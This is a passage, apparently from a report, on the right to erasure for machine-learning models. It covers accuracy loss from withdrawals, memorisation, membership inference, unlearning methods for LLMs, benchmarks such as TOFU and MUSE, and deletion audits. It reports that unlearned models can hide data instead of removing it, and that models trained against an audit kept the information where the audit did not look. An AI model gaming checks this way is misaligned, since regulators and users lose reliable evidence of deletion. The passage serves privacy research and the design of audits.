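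To retrain a model without a person's records, the company only has to find them in the dataset and leave them out, without having to locate them in the model's parameters. Proof of memorisation matters for cheaper remedies, such as a filter or an edit to the finished model, because the company has to know what it is trying to remove. A fair rule would be to leave her records out of the next training run whether or not the current model memorised them, and to require evidence only if she wants a remedy sooner. This works only while the company still has the training data. If it has deleted the dataset, her only evidence is what the model outputs in response to prompts she can think of.

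## How much accuracy is lost when people withdraw, and who loses it

If a company leaves someone's records out of its next training run, the new model is trained on slightly less data and may give all its users slightly worse answers. How much worse depends on how many people withdraw and whether other people's data can replace theirs.

### The loss on average

More data makes a model better, but each addition helps less than the one before. A common approximation is:

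reducible error = c · n^(−b)

Here n is the number of records, c is a constant that depends on the task, and b sets how quickly the error falls as n grows. Reducible error is the part that more data would remove. Some mistakes remain however much data a model has. For example, nobody can tell from "see you" alone which word a person will type next.

If a fraction w of the people withdraw at random, the reducible error grows by a factor of (1 − w)^(−b), whatever the values of c and n.

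| Data withdrawn at random | Rise in reducible error if b = 0.1 | Rise in reducible error if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 12% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 41% |

Both values of b are only illustrations. Ten times as much data removes about a fifth of the reducible error if b is 0.1, and about two-thirds if b is 0.5. The percentages apply only to the reducible error. Suppose a model gets 30 answers in 100 wrong, and more data could fix 10 of them. Losing a random fifth of the data would then raise the number of wrong answers to about 30.2 in 100 if b is 0.1, or 31.2 if b is 0.5.

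In the earlier keyboard example, one user in a hundred asks for deletion each year. If no new users replaced them, the company would lose just under a tenth of its data in ten years, and with b = 0.1 the reducible error would be about 1% higher. One user leaving a pool of 1.5 million raises that error by about seven parts in a hundred million. So a company cannot credibly refuse a single request on the grounds that its model would get worse on average. It has to argue from the effect of many requests, and on these figures that argument is weak unless a large share of users ask.

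The rule assumes that people withdraw at random, leaving a smaller sample of the same mixture. Real requests are unlikely to be random, since people who ask for deletion presumably differ from people who don't.

### Simulated and real withdrawals

Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023), in *Delete My Account*, tested random withdrawal and uneven withdrawal, in which some records were at least twice as likely to be deleted as others. They used four public datasets, made up of 30,162 American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, 20,640 Californian housing records, 1,473 records on contraceptive choice and 830 on breast tumours. They trained four common kinds of classifier, deleted a growing share of the records, and compared the results. In the uneven runs, for instance, high earners were twice as likely to leave the census data, and patients with malignant tumours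 were twice as likely to leave the tumour data.

Random deletion destabilized the scores more than it lowered them. Deletion did more harm when it depended on what the model had to predict, but even then the average loss was negligible until about 20% of the records were gone. The effect also varied with the other characteristics that made people more likely to withdraw. The census models scored clearly worse when married people were more likely to leave, but hardly any worse when people under 45 were. On the housing data, some classifiers scored better when owners of expensive houses were more likely to leave.

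The scores fluctuated so much that a loss of 2% of the reducible error would have been undetectable. Dam and colleagues also had to make up the withdrawal patterns, because they found no research on who uses the right to erasure. They suggest that marginalised people might use it more, to protect themselves from harassment, but so might wealthy people, who may know their rights better and feel they have more to hide. A model would lose quite different knowledge in each case.

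Economists have studied actual losses of data. Aridor, Che and Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), estimated that the GDPR cut the number of consumers whom one data company could observe on travel websites by about 12.5%. They found no clear lasting damage to the company's predictions of consumer behavior. The company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, probably because many of those who opted out had previously deleted their cookies, which had filled the data with short, misleading histories. Chiou and Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines shortened the time they kept users' searches. These companies still had enormous amounts of data, so the findings are weak evidence about a hospital with 830 patients.

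### What language models lose when websites refuse

The largest experiments concern websites that refuse to let AI companies copy their pages. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a collection of educational web pages and removed every page whose site's robots.txt file disallowed AI companies' crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the text. They then trained one language model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

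Over ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without text whose owners had refused averaged 42.8, and the model trained with that text averaged 42.5. The first model's lead comes from a single test, on working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2. On the other nine tests it averaged 41.1 against 41.4. Both 0.3-point gaps are small enough to be noise. Fan and colleagues also trained a model without the pages of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had refused. This removed another 4% of the text, and the model averaged 42.6.

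Accuracy did fall on narrower subjects. The model trained without the refused pages was worse at facts that come from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues also took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from nine medical sites that had refused, such as WebMD. Adding the medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news or mathematics pages made no consistent difference.

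The news result is less reassuring than it looks, because the refusals did not remove all the news. Fan and colleagues searched the collection for long runs of text that also appear in *New York Times* articles. They found such text in 0.354% of the documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. A model loses little when a publisher withdraws a text that remains available in copies. It also loses little when someone withdraws one of many copies of their personal data, but that withdrawal does little for the person.

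Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre have applied the same policy to a much larger model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They applied the refusals of January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. Before any training as a chatbot, the large version compared with other models of 2024 and 2025 as follows:

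| Model | Parameters | Average on language understanding | Average on factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 69.8 | 72.5 |

Apertus matches Llama on understanding but scores about eight points lower on facts. This is roughly what one would expect if withdrawal removed particular facts and left general patterns alone. The comparison cannot show that withdrawal was the cause, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues also gave about 40% of the training text to languages other than English and used a training method that skips some tokens to keep the model from memorising passages. They did not train a matching model without the filters. Fan and colleagues did, but at a size where models memorise little, and they leave open whether the gap would grow in larger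 ones. The next step would be to train two large models that differ only in the refused pages, which nobody seems to have done publicly.

Personal erasure requests would probably remove much less than 8% of a training set. Bourtoule and colleagues cited a rate of one request per million items from Google's experience. At that rate, the effect on scores like these would be far too small to detect.

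### Why rare cases are different

Accuracy can fall only slightly on average and still be lost entirely for a few people. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It sets out to explain why successful models often fit almost every training example, including odd and mislabelled ones, although this counts as a fault under standard theory.

He models data as a mixture of many kinds of case. For a model that diagnoses skin conditions, the kinds might include ordinary eczema, eczema on a scarred hand, and a rash that one particular drug causes in a few patients. The argument goes like this:

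1. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare, which is what "long tail" means. The learner doesn't know beforehand how frequent any kind is.
2. The learner often cannot work out the right answer for one kind from the others, so it can only guess about a kind it has never seen.
3. In a dataset of n records, some kinds turn up exactly once. To get such a kind right in future, the learner has to remember the answer attached to that one record.
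4. Remembering is useless if the kind is so rare that no one will meet it again, but useful if the kind makes up about one case in n, because then it will probably come back.
5. The learner has only one record to go on and cannot tell which of these is true. If it wants to get the returning kinds right, it has to remember the useless records as well.

Feldman's theorem turns this into a minimum cost. For kinds with one example it is:

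expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (number of single-example kinds the model gets wrong on the training data)

The multiplier τ₁ is the frequency one should expect a kind to have, given that it turned up exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over all the frequencies that kinds might have. The chance that a kind appears exactly once in n records is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). The extra α in the numerator makes the ratio the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

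Feldman calculates the loss for a standard long-tailed pattern, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 records, about 17% of the records are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten possible answers, a model that ignores all these records loses about 7 points of accuracy, on top of the roughly 15% error that no learner could avoid.

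The total loss of accuracy can be far larger than the loss from any one record. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 records are each the only example of their kind, and each of these kinds makes up about one in 100,000 future cases. A model that learns none of these kinds can lose up to 10 percentage points of accuracy (10,000 times 1/100,000), or less if it guesses some of those cases correctly. A model that fails to learn just one loses about 0.001 point.

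A kind with only one example disappears from the data when the person who contributed it withdraws. If a fifth of the people left at random, about 2,000 of the 10,000 such kinds would disappear, and accuracy would fall by up to 2 points. Kinds with two examples are much less likely to disappear, since both people would have to leave, which would happen about 4% of the time.

When the only person with a certain kind of case withdraws her data, the model's average accuracy hardly changes, but the whole loss falls on the people most like her. If the model handles a million cases a day, about ten people a day may get wrong answers that her record would have prevented. Another record of the same kind would also prevent them, so a hospital that loses its only record of a rare drug reaction can ask other patients who have had that reaction to contribute theirs.

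The GDPR does not seem to let a hospital keep a patient's record just because it is rare. Losing one record in 100,000 would seldom harm a study enough for the research exception in Article 17 to apply, but losing the only record of a disease in a study of that disease might.

### What the theorem does not show

Feldman also proves that if no kind of example has a frequency anywhere near one in n, where n is the number of training examples, then ignoring the kinds that appear only once in the training data reduces accuracy very little, even when there are very many of them. Whether removing rare records would make a particular model less accurate therefore depends on its data. A company that cites Feldman to justify retaining personal data should have to show that its data include kinds with frequencies near one in n.

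The model also needs to remember only the answer for an unusual case, which in the skin example is that the rash was a drug reaction. The theorem does not imply that the model must keep the patient's name or address. Feldman notes that neural networks do memorise more than the answers, and that a separate result shows a good learner has to retain information about whole records for some kinds of data. The theorem is about classification, so it does not justify a chatbot reciting a private person's phone number.

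To extend the theorem from his simplest setting to pictures and text, Feldman has to assume that a model which gets one member of a kind right will tend to get the others right. He shows that this holds for some simple methods and argues that it probably holds for neural networks. Good general training can also weaken the argument, because a model that has already learned a lot about skin may recognise the drug rash without having seen it.

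Some of the records a model memorises are wrong. Li and colleagues argue that existing theory fails to distinguish valid but unusual records from errors, and that privacy methods which suppress both discard examples the model needs to treat minorities fairly. They describe a proposed way to tell the two apart by comparing separately trained models, which tend to agree about a valid rare case and disagree about an error. If this works reliably, a company could delete the erroneous records, and the people behind them could withdraw, without making the model worse for anyone.

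In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) roughly measured how much the tail contributes to accuracy. From each of two standard sets of 50,000 small photographs, they removed the 5,000 whose use in training was easiest to detect from a model, mostly unusual or mislabelled pictures. Models trained on the remaining 45,000 were at most two percentage points less accurate. This is well below the 10 points in the round example, partly because many of the removed pictures were probably useless outliers. It is still a sizeable loss for a tenth of the data, since with b = 0.1, removing a random tenth would raise the reducible error by only about 1%, a small fraction of a point for a model that is already fairly accurate.

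### When a whole group leaves

Withdrawals can reduce accuracy for a group with thousands of members, just as they can for a category with a single example. Suppose 10,000 of a keyboard's million users write in a minority language, and half of them withdraw. The company loses 0.5% of its data, which raises the overall reducible error by about 0.05% if b = 0.1. But if the model learns the language only from its speakers, the reducible error on that language rises by about 7%, or by 41% if b = 0.5. The speakers who stayed get a worse keyboard because others withdrew, while the company's overall score barely changes.

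People who have good reason to distrust a company are perhaps the most likely to withdraw, and if so, the model gets worse at serving them. The gap between men and women in noyb's survey about Meta suggests some imbalance in who withdraws.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, looked for such effects in three datasets common in fairness research, covering American incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, and reoffending by criminal defendants. They compared three ways of updating a small neural network after deletions: retraining from scratch, sharding, and subtracting the saved training updates of every batch that contained a deleted record. Subtraction has the flaw described earlier for the keyboard model. Their four fairness measures all compare groups. One is the difference between the shares of men and women who the model predicts will earn a high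 income.

Deleting between 1% and 20% of the records at random changed neither fairness nor accuracy much, although the scores on the bank data varied widely. Deleting half the records of one group, either the one the model favoured or the one it disfavoured, changed accuracy by less than 5% and the fairness of the retrained models only slightly. Sharded models tended to be fairer. When the designers had put the people likely to withdraw into the same shards, sharding gave the best result in nine out of ten comparisons on one of the main measures.

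Bourtoule and colleagues had feared that grouping people in this way would make predictions about them worse. The result is only weak evidence against this. The measures compare groups with each other, so a model can score better by getting worse for the group that was ahead, and sharding had already reduced accuracy somewhat on the two larger datasets. Half of a large group is still a lot of people, and Zhang and colleagues did not test small groups, where the most harm is expected from the arithmetic.

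### Leaving can expose the people who stay

The records whose removal reduces accuracy most also tend to be the most exposed, because when a model depends on a single record for an answer, its output tends to reveal that the record was in the training data. The patient with the rare drug reaction therefore has a stronger reason than most to withdraw, and her withdrawal reduces accuracy for other patients more than most withdrawals do. Carlini and colleagues found that when people like her leave, others can become the most exposed.

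Researchers trained 200,000 image classifiers on random halves of a set of 50,000 photographs to measure, for each photograph, how well an attacker could tell whether it had been used in training. They allowed the attacker to wrongly identify only one in 10,000 of the unused photographs as training data. At that error rate, the attacker correctly identified 1.5% of the training photographs. Most of these were among the 5,000 most exposed, and the rate for the other 45,000 was 0.1%.

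Removing the 5,000 should therefore have left an attacker with a success rate of about 0.1%, but when Carlini and colleagues removed them and trained new models, the rate was 0.6%. Pictures that had been safe became exposed once the more unusual pictures around them were removed. Removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, had no such effect. Carlini and colleagues also ruled out chance, duplicate pictures, and the model having freed up room to memorise something else as explanations.

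Removing a few people's data can be enough to expose someone else. For ten pictures that had become much easier to detect, removing the 25 others that had done most to hide each one produced more than half of the increase. In one case, removing ten pictures raised the attacker's success rate from 66% to 81%, when guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

This creates a problem for the European test of whether a model is anonymous, which the model has to pass for every person in the data. A company might test its model and find that one person's record is safe, then delete other people's records at their request and make that record unsafe. It would have to repeat the test after every round of deletions. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker could choose which records to have deleted to expose a particular person, though the attacker would need some control over those records.

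The finding comes from models trained on small photographs, and it may not carry over to language models or medical records. Even if it does, it is a poor reason to refuse deletion. The people in the second layer are at most about as exposed as the people in the first layer were, and it would be odd to keep the first group's data to protect the second. Because the leak comes from how the model learns, it is better to limit what the model can retain about anyone.

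### Advice that stops working

Deletion can even affect people who are not in the training data. When a lender's model scores an applicant too low for a loan, the lender can tell her what would change the result, such as earning $500 more a month. Researchers call this recourse. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) examines how this advice can fail if the lender then deletes some people's records and updates the model. The applicant may follow the advice for a year and still be turned down by the new model.

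They tested this on records of 21,790 American law students, where the model predicts first-year grades, and on records of people with home-equity loans, where it predicts repayment. Everyone who scored below the median received advice on how to get above it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then searched for the deletions that would do the most damage. With a linear model, removing about five records invalidated up to 95% of all the advice. With a model that approximates a very wide neural network, it took about nine. (Their abstract puts the number at two, and their list of contributions at one, but the results they describe in detail are closer to five and nine.)

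The advice is so fragile because the methods that produce it look for the smallest change that will work, so that nobody is told to double her salary when a small raise would do. This leaves the applicant barely over the approval line, and a slight shift in the model puts her back below it. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that, for linear models, deleting unusual records that the model fits badly shifts the line most. The people with such records are largely the same people who have the most reason to ask for deletion.

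Their figures describe the worst case, in which the five most influential people out of thousands ask to leave. Random deletions did far less damage. A lender also moves the line for approval whenever it retrains on new customers' data, so the right to be forgotten adds to an existing problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried leaving the most influential records out of the training data from the start, but in their first results this lowered the share of failed advice by six percentage points at most. A simpler remedy would be for the lender to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes.

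## Whether a large language model can be made to forget without retraining

Retraining a chatbot's model could cost tens of millions of euros, and shards or removable modules help only companies that chose them before training, which most developers of large language models did not. These developers can still use approximate unlearning, which trains the finished model a little further so that it ends up close to the model that retraining without the deleted records would have produced. This is quick. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) timed two common methods in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, using a model with about a billion parameters and a small set of questions and answers. One pass through the data took 39 seconds with one method and 73 with the other.

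### Pushing one thing down and holding the rest up

Most of these methods minimise an objective with two main terms. The survey by Xu and colleagues gives the general form, which also has an optional third term to keep the parameters near their old values. The two main terms are:

J(θ) = λ₁ · L_forget(θ) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and L_retain is low when it does well on the retain set. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses. Methods differ mainly in how they define L_forget.

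Gradient ascent is the simplest choice. It runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the deleted text becomes less probable. Its forgetting term is:

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log p_θ(y | x)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives the deleted text y after the prompt x. This does not really undo the training, for the same reason the keyboard company could not subtract one user's updates.

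Gradient ascent also damages the model's general abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that these soon dropped to zero and that the model began to produce gibberish. This happens because log p has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a deleted sentence from 10% to 1% lowers L_GA by 2.3, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 2.3, and so on without end, long after the sentence has stopped appearing in any answer. Training therefore keeps changing the parameters just as strongly, and the model uses the same parameters for everything else. The forgetting itself improved briefly and then got worse, because a model that had never seen the deleted text would not write gibberish about it.

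Zhang and colleagues fixed this with negative preference optimisation, or NPO. They started from a way of training chatbots in which people compare two answers and the developer trains the model towards the one they prefer. NPO keeps only the rejected answer, and treats the deleted text as that answer:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), where r = p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)

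The reference p_ref is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and β is a positive number that sets how soon the push fades. This term cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, with a weight on each example:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 once the text is ten times less probable than it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less probable. NPO therefore barely changes the parameters in response to text whose probability has already fallen sharply. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, though it does still move towards it.

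A third family of methods changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for the tokens in a text. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, text from the forget set produces numbers near a random target, while text from the retain set produces the same numbers as before. This leaves the later layers without useful information when a deleted subject comes up. Researchers developed RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons, and it suits that purpose better than it suits erasure. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, classify it as obfuscation, because a model that never read about someone would not break down when asked about her.

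All three approaches require a choice about how much to suppress. Suppressing only the exact deleted sentence leaves the model able to produce paraphrases of it, while suppressing more also affects answers that the remaining data support. Suppose a woman's deleted posts say that she is a dentist in Lyon, and a newspaper article in the remaining data says so too. A retrained model might still give "dentist" a probability of 30%. If an unlearning method limits that answer to 5%, the resulting model must differ from the retrained one by at least 25 percentage points on that question. Cong and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap is at least ρ − α, where ρ is the probability that the retrained model would put on the suppressed answers and α is the most that the method allows.

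Their own method, EASE, tries to estimate how much the deleted records contributed to each possible answer and to subtract only that. It uses two small helper models, one trained on the deleted records and similar retained records, and the other trained only on the similar retained records. Each time the original model answers, EASE subtracts the first helper's output and adds back the second's. EASE scored better than the rival methods in most of their tests. For someone making an erasure request, though, it is closer to an output filter than to deletion, because the original model is unchanged and the company now has an extra model deliberately trained on the data it was supposed to delete.

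### Keeping score with invented authors

Retraining a large model just to check an unlearning method is impractical. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the problem with 4,000 questions and answers, 20 about each of 200 fictitious authors (*UnlearningSoup*, 2026). Researchers train an existing model on all 200 authors, then use an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. They can also train a second copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, which takes little computation and gives them the retrained model for comparison.

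TOFU scores a model on forget quality and model utility. To measure forget quality, researchers calculate, for each question about a deleted author, the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to reworded correct answers and to wrong ones. A statistical test compares these ratios with the retrained model's, and its p-value is the score, according to *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026). The score is near 1 when the test finds no difference and near 0 when it finds a clear one. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and facts about the world, according to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), so one very low score greatly lowers the result.

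When the grade is a p-value, a method can score well on a small task for forgetting that would fail on a large one, because the test detects differences more easily when it has more questions. The smallest TOFU task has 40 questions about deleted authors and the largest has 400 (*BLADE* (2026)). With 40 questions, the two sets of ratios can differ by about 30 percentage points at their widest before the test reports a difference at the usual 5% level. With 400, the limit is about 10 points.

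MUSE, from the same period, uses real news articles and books and sets six criteria. The model should no longer recite deleted passages, answer questions about their content, or reveal that they were in the training data. It should keep its abilities on the retain set, and it should continue to do all this as the forget set grows and deletion requests accumulate. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes how to measure each criterion.

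Cong and colleagues published the following scores in November 2026. The TOFU figures are for removing 20 of the 200 authors from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The MUSE figures are for news, with answers scored out of 100.

| Model | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | MUSE, questions on deleted news | MUSE, questions on kept news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.69 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
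| Retrained without the data | 0.99 | 0.71 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.56 | 0.54 | 32.9 | 46.5 |
| RMU | not tested | not tested | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| EASE | 0.57 | 0.66 | 32.3 | 49.9 |

The target score for deleted news is 31.7 rather than zero, because a model that never saw the articles can still get part of an answer right. NPO and EASE come close to this target, but NPO loses 9 points and EASE nearly 6 on the news the model was supposed to keep. Retraining loses nothing on that news, so in these tests the unlearning method, not the missing data, reduces performance for everyone else. This matches the experiments with websites that refuse AI crawlers, where average scores hardly changed.

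MUSE is a severe test because its news task removes a third of the documents, but NPO also lowered utility from 0.71 to 0.61 when it removed only 2 of TOFU's 200 authors. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that both benchmarks add the data to be removed in a short extra round of training, whereas a person's data in a real chatbot usually arrived during the main training run, mixed with everything else. Success on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method could remove a 2014 forum post from such a chatbot.

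### Information that comes back

The results most damaging to unlearning come from training the model further afterward. Xu, Yue and colleagues (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 2025; ICML 2026) used unlearning to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from a model with 6 billion parameters. Gradient ascent, with a term to protect the data to be kept, lowered the model's accuracy on the deleted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One brief round of further training on the deleted text raised it back to about 77%. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the deleted text was enough to restore performance.

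A model that had never seen the deleted text would also improve if trained on it, so relearning alone does not show that the knowledge survived unlearning. Xu and colleagues address this partly by comparing the model's internal representations before and after unlearning. After a single request, the representations were almost identical to the originals, which suggests that the method had changed the final answers but left most of the knowledge in place.

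Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, used a stronger control. They trained the unlearned models again on some of the deleted TOFU authors and tested them on others, and put a model that had never seen any of those authors through the same training. Any extra recovery in the unlearned models must then come from something they had kept. They also looked directly for retained information in 398 publicly available unlearned models, using only questions where a model did not give the deleted author's name. They checked whether the name still ranked among the ten most likely words in a readout of the model's middle layers. On a scale where 0 is the retrained model and 1 the original, the typical unlearned model scored 0.69, and 85% scored above the retrained model. Models unlearned with NPO did much better, with a typical score of 0, though some still failed.

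Models with higher scores recovered the deleted authors faster, so the readout is a useful warning, but it could not predict which facts would return.

Compression can also bring deleted information back. Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware or on a phone. Unlearning usually changes each parameter very little, and rounding can cancel the change. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.43 to 0.42 and the company then rounds to one decimal place, both become 0.4. Song and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which coarse rounding alone restored much of the forgotten content. A company might test the full model, find nothing, and then unknowingly ship a compressed version that reproduces the deleted record.

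One reply is that these are faults of particular methods. Xu and colleagues found a setting in which the deleted text stayed forgotten, by updating only the parameters that mattered most for it. The model's accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But its accuracy on the text it was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. The test was also easier than the one other methods had failed, because Xu and colleagues did not retrain the model on any of the deleted text.

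Yoon and colleagues think the field's vocabulary has partly misled researchers. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely listed set of records, with a model retrained without those records as the standard. Researchers now also use the term for making a model refuse to help build bombs, replacing one fact with another, and blocking questions about a celebrity. Those aims are reasonable, but a blanket refusal achieves them and would also score well on a test that only counts wrong answers. Some later studies have used TOFU as such a test, without its retrained model.

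An erasure request does not fit neatly on either side of their distinction. A person asks a company to forget her without listing the records to delete. The company has to compile that list, and any record it misses will keep influencing the model however good the unlearning method is. Yoon and colleagues also want tests for abilities that a model derived from deleted data, such as skill at mathematics learned from someone else's worked solutions. Such tests matter a great deal to a publisher whose textbooks trained the model, but hardly at all for one person's 400 sentences.

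### When forgetting gives someone away

Unlearning can harm the person it is meant to protect. A method that overcorrects leaves the model worse at predicting her text than text it has never seen, which is itself a sign that her text was in the training data. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, call this a Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous. MUSE measures it on a scale where 0 matches the retrained model, negative values mean that traces remain, and positive values mean that the method overcorrected. In tests by Cong and colleagues, the original model scored −99, NPO +109 and EASE +31.

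Exact deletion avoids overshooting, but as with sharded models, someone who compares the model before and after may still be able to tell whose data was removed. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained small language models on 1,000 records and deleted 200 by retraining without them. Given one deleted and one retained record, the best methods for comparing the two versions picked the deleted one more than 99 times out of 100. Deletions are rarer in practice, and if only one record in a hundred had been deleted, Gulati and Wunder project that between 37% and 79% of the flagged records would actually have been deleted.

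An attacker needs both versions of the model and a list of candidate records, so the threat is mainly from insiders and to models whose parameters anyone can download, since old copies remain in circulation. The models in the experiment were also trained on each record six times, which leaves unusually strong traces. Still, the result applies to retraining, the remedy that lawyers consider safest. A company that publishes its model's parameters and retrains to remove a handful of people's data could be publishing evidence of who they are. Handling many requests together would at least make it harder to tell who asked and when, provided that each release also differs from the last in other ways.

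### Two attempts at proof

If unlearning often hides information without removing it, people need a way to check whether the information is gone. Two papers from November 2026 propose ways to do this and reach quite different conclusions about how hard checking is.

Gulati and Wunder first examined how researchers test for forgetting. A common check compares the deleted records with records the model has never seen. If the two groups can't be told apart, which gives a score near 0.5, researchers conclude that the model has forgotten. On one widely used collection of books, models retrained without the deleted records scored 0.12 and 0.26, so the check failed models that had nothing to forget. In the one case they examined further, the cause seemed to be that the "unseen" books came from a different population. When they compared the deleted books with unused ones from the same pool, the score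 moved to 0.52.

Their audit therefore uses a benchmark only if exact retraining passes it. A candidate model then has to meet several conditions in the same run:

- nobody can tell the deleted records from comparable unseen ones, with a score between 0.45 and 0.55;
- its error on the deleted records has moved at least half as far as retraining would have moved it, while its error on the kept records has moved by no more than a fifth of that distance;
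- it is at most 10% worse at predicting kept and new text, as measured by perplexity.

Exact retraining passed every time, but no tested setting of three approximate methods, including a version of NPO, passed all the conditions. At four of its seven strengths, gradient ascent passed the first condition on average, but its perplexity on the kept records was between 13 times and 49 million times worse. An audit that checked only that average would have certified these badly damaged models as having forgotten the records. The experiments covered two families of small models and only records added in extra training, so they do not show that these methods must fail on larger models.

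Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what a company could show a person who wants proof that their data was forgotten. They scored eleven unlearning methods on TOFU for forgetting, retained ability, resistance to detection by outsiders, and "auditability". For auditability, the company calculates how much less probability the new model assigns to each record than the old model did. A large gap for the deleted records and a gap close to zero for the others is evidence that the company acted on the right data. None of the methods met all four criteria. NPO, for example, failed only on retained ability.

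When a method leaves too small a gap to serve as evidence, they deliberately widen it by training the model further until every deleted record is, on average, about 400 times less probable per token than before. Ordinary users would notice such a gap, so the company answers them with the original model instead of the edited one. It measures the gap for each answer and, if the gap is large, has the original model try again without the words that caused it.

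On TOFU this raised the average scores on all four criteria. On MUSE's news task, the score for retained ability fell from 0.57 to 0.38, because the deleted and retained articles share so many names and phrases that the check rejected good answers. A more serious problem is that the company keeps using a model that still contains the person's data, and she gets proof only that the company has a detector for her records. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that the gap could help an attacker recover the deleted data if the parameters leaked, so they consider the method unsuitable for models that anyone can download.

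Song and colleagues found another reason for caution. When they trained models to lower the score in their own audit, the score fell, but the models afterwards recovered the deleted authors more fully. Training had taught them to keep the information where the audit did not measure it. The method of Tiwary and colleagues trains the model on the same statistic that the company later presents as evidence, so it risks the same problem.

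### What a regulator would need to accept a deletion

If the claimant in CNIL's insurance example complained to the regulator and the developer replied that its model had unlearned her claim, the regulator would first need to know which records the unlearning covered, including copies and summaries. Even perfect unlearning would leave part of her data in the model if the developer had missed some of those records.

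The regulator would then need to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Marino and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure how close a large unlearned model is to a retrained one, so researchers rely on substitutes such as accuracy and attacks. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining for a few sample deletions to show that the audit works, then using it on other requests without retraining. An insurer could afford that. But as they point out, a company that can afford to retrain for a request can use the retrained model. The audit is therefore strongest for small models, which need it least because they can be retrained. For a chatbot that costs €50 million to train, the regulator would probably have to accept controls run on a smaller model of the same design, which is much weaker evidence.

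The limits for judging deletion should be fixed before anyone sees the results. The survey by Xu and colleagues sets out such a rule, in which the remaining influence of the data must stay below one limit, the kept abilities above another, and unrelated changes below a third. This must hold for every route by which the data could surface, every kind of attack tested and every date of testing. A company that skips a test has not supported its claim of deletion, even if it passes all the others. The tests would have to cover the compressed versions that customers use and the model after its next routine update. In Gulati and Wunder's controls, a routine update that deleted nothing moved a model 6% to 13% as far as a real deletion would. The regulator should also keep at least one test secret until the company has finished, given what happened when Song and colleagues trained against their own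 test.

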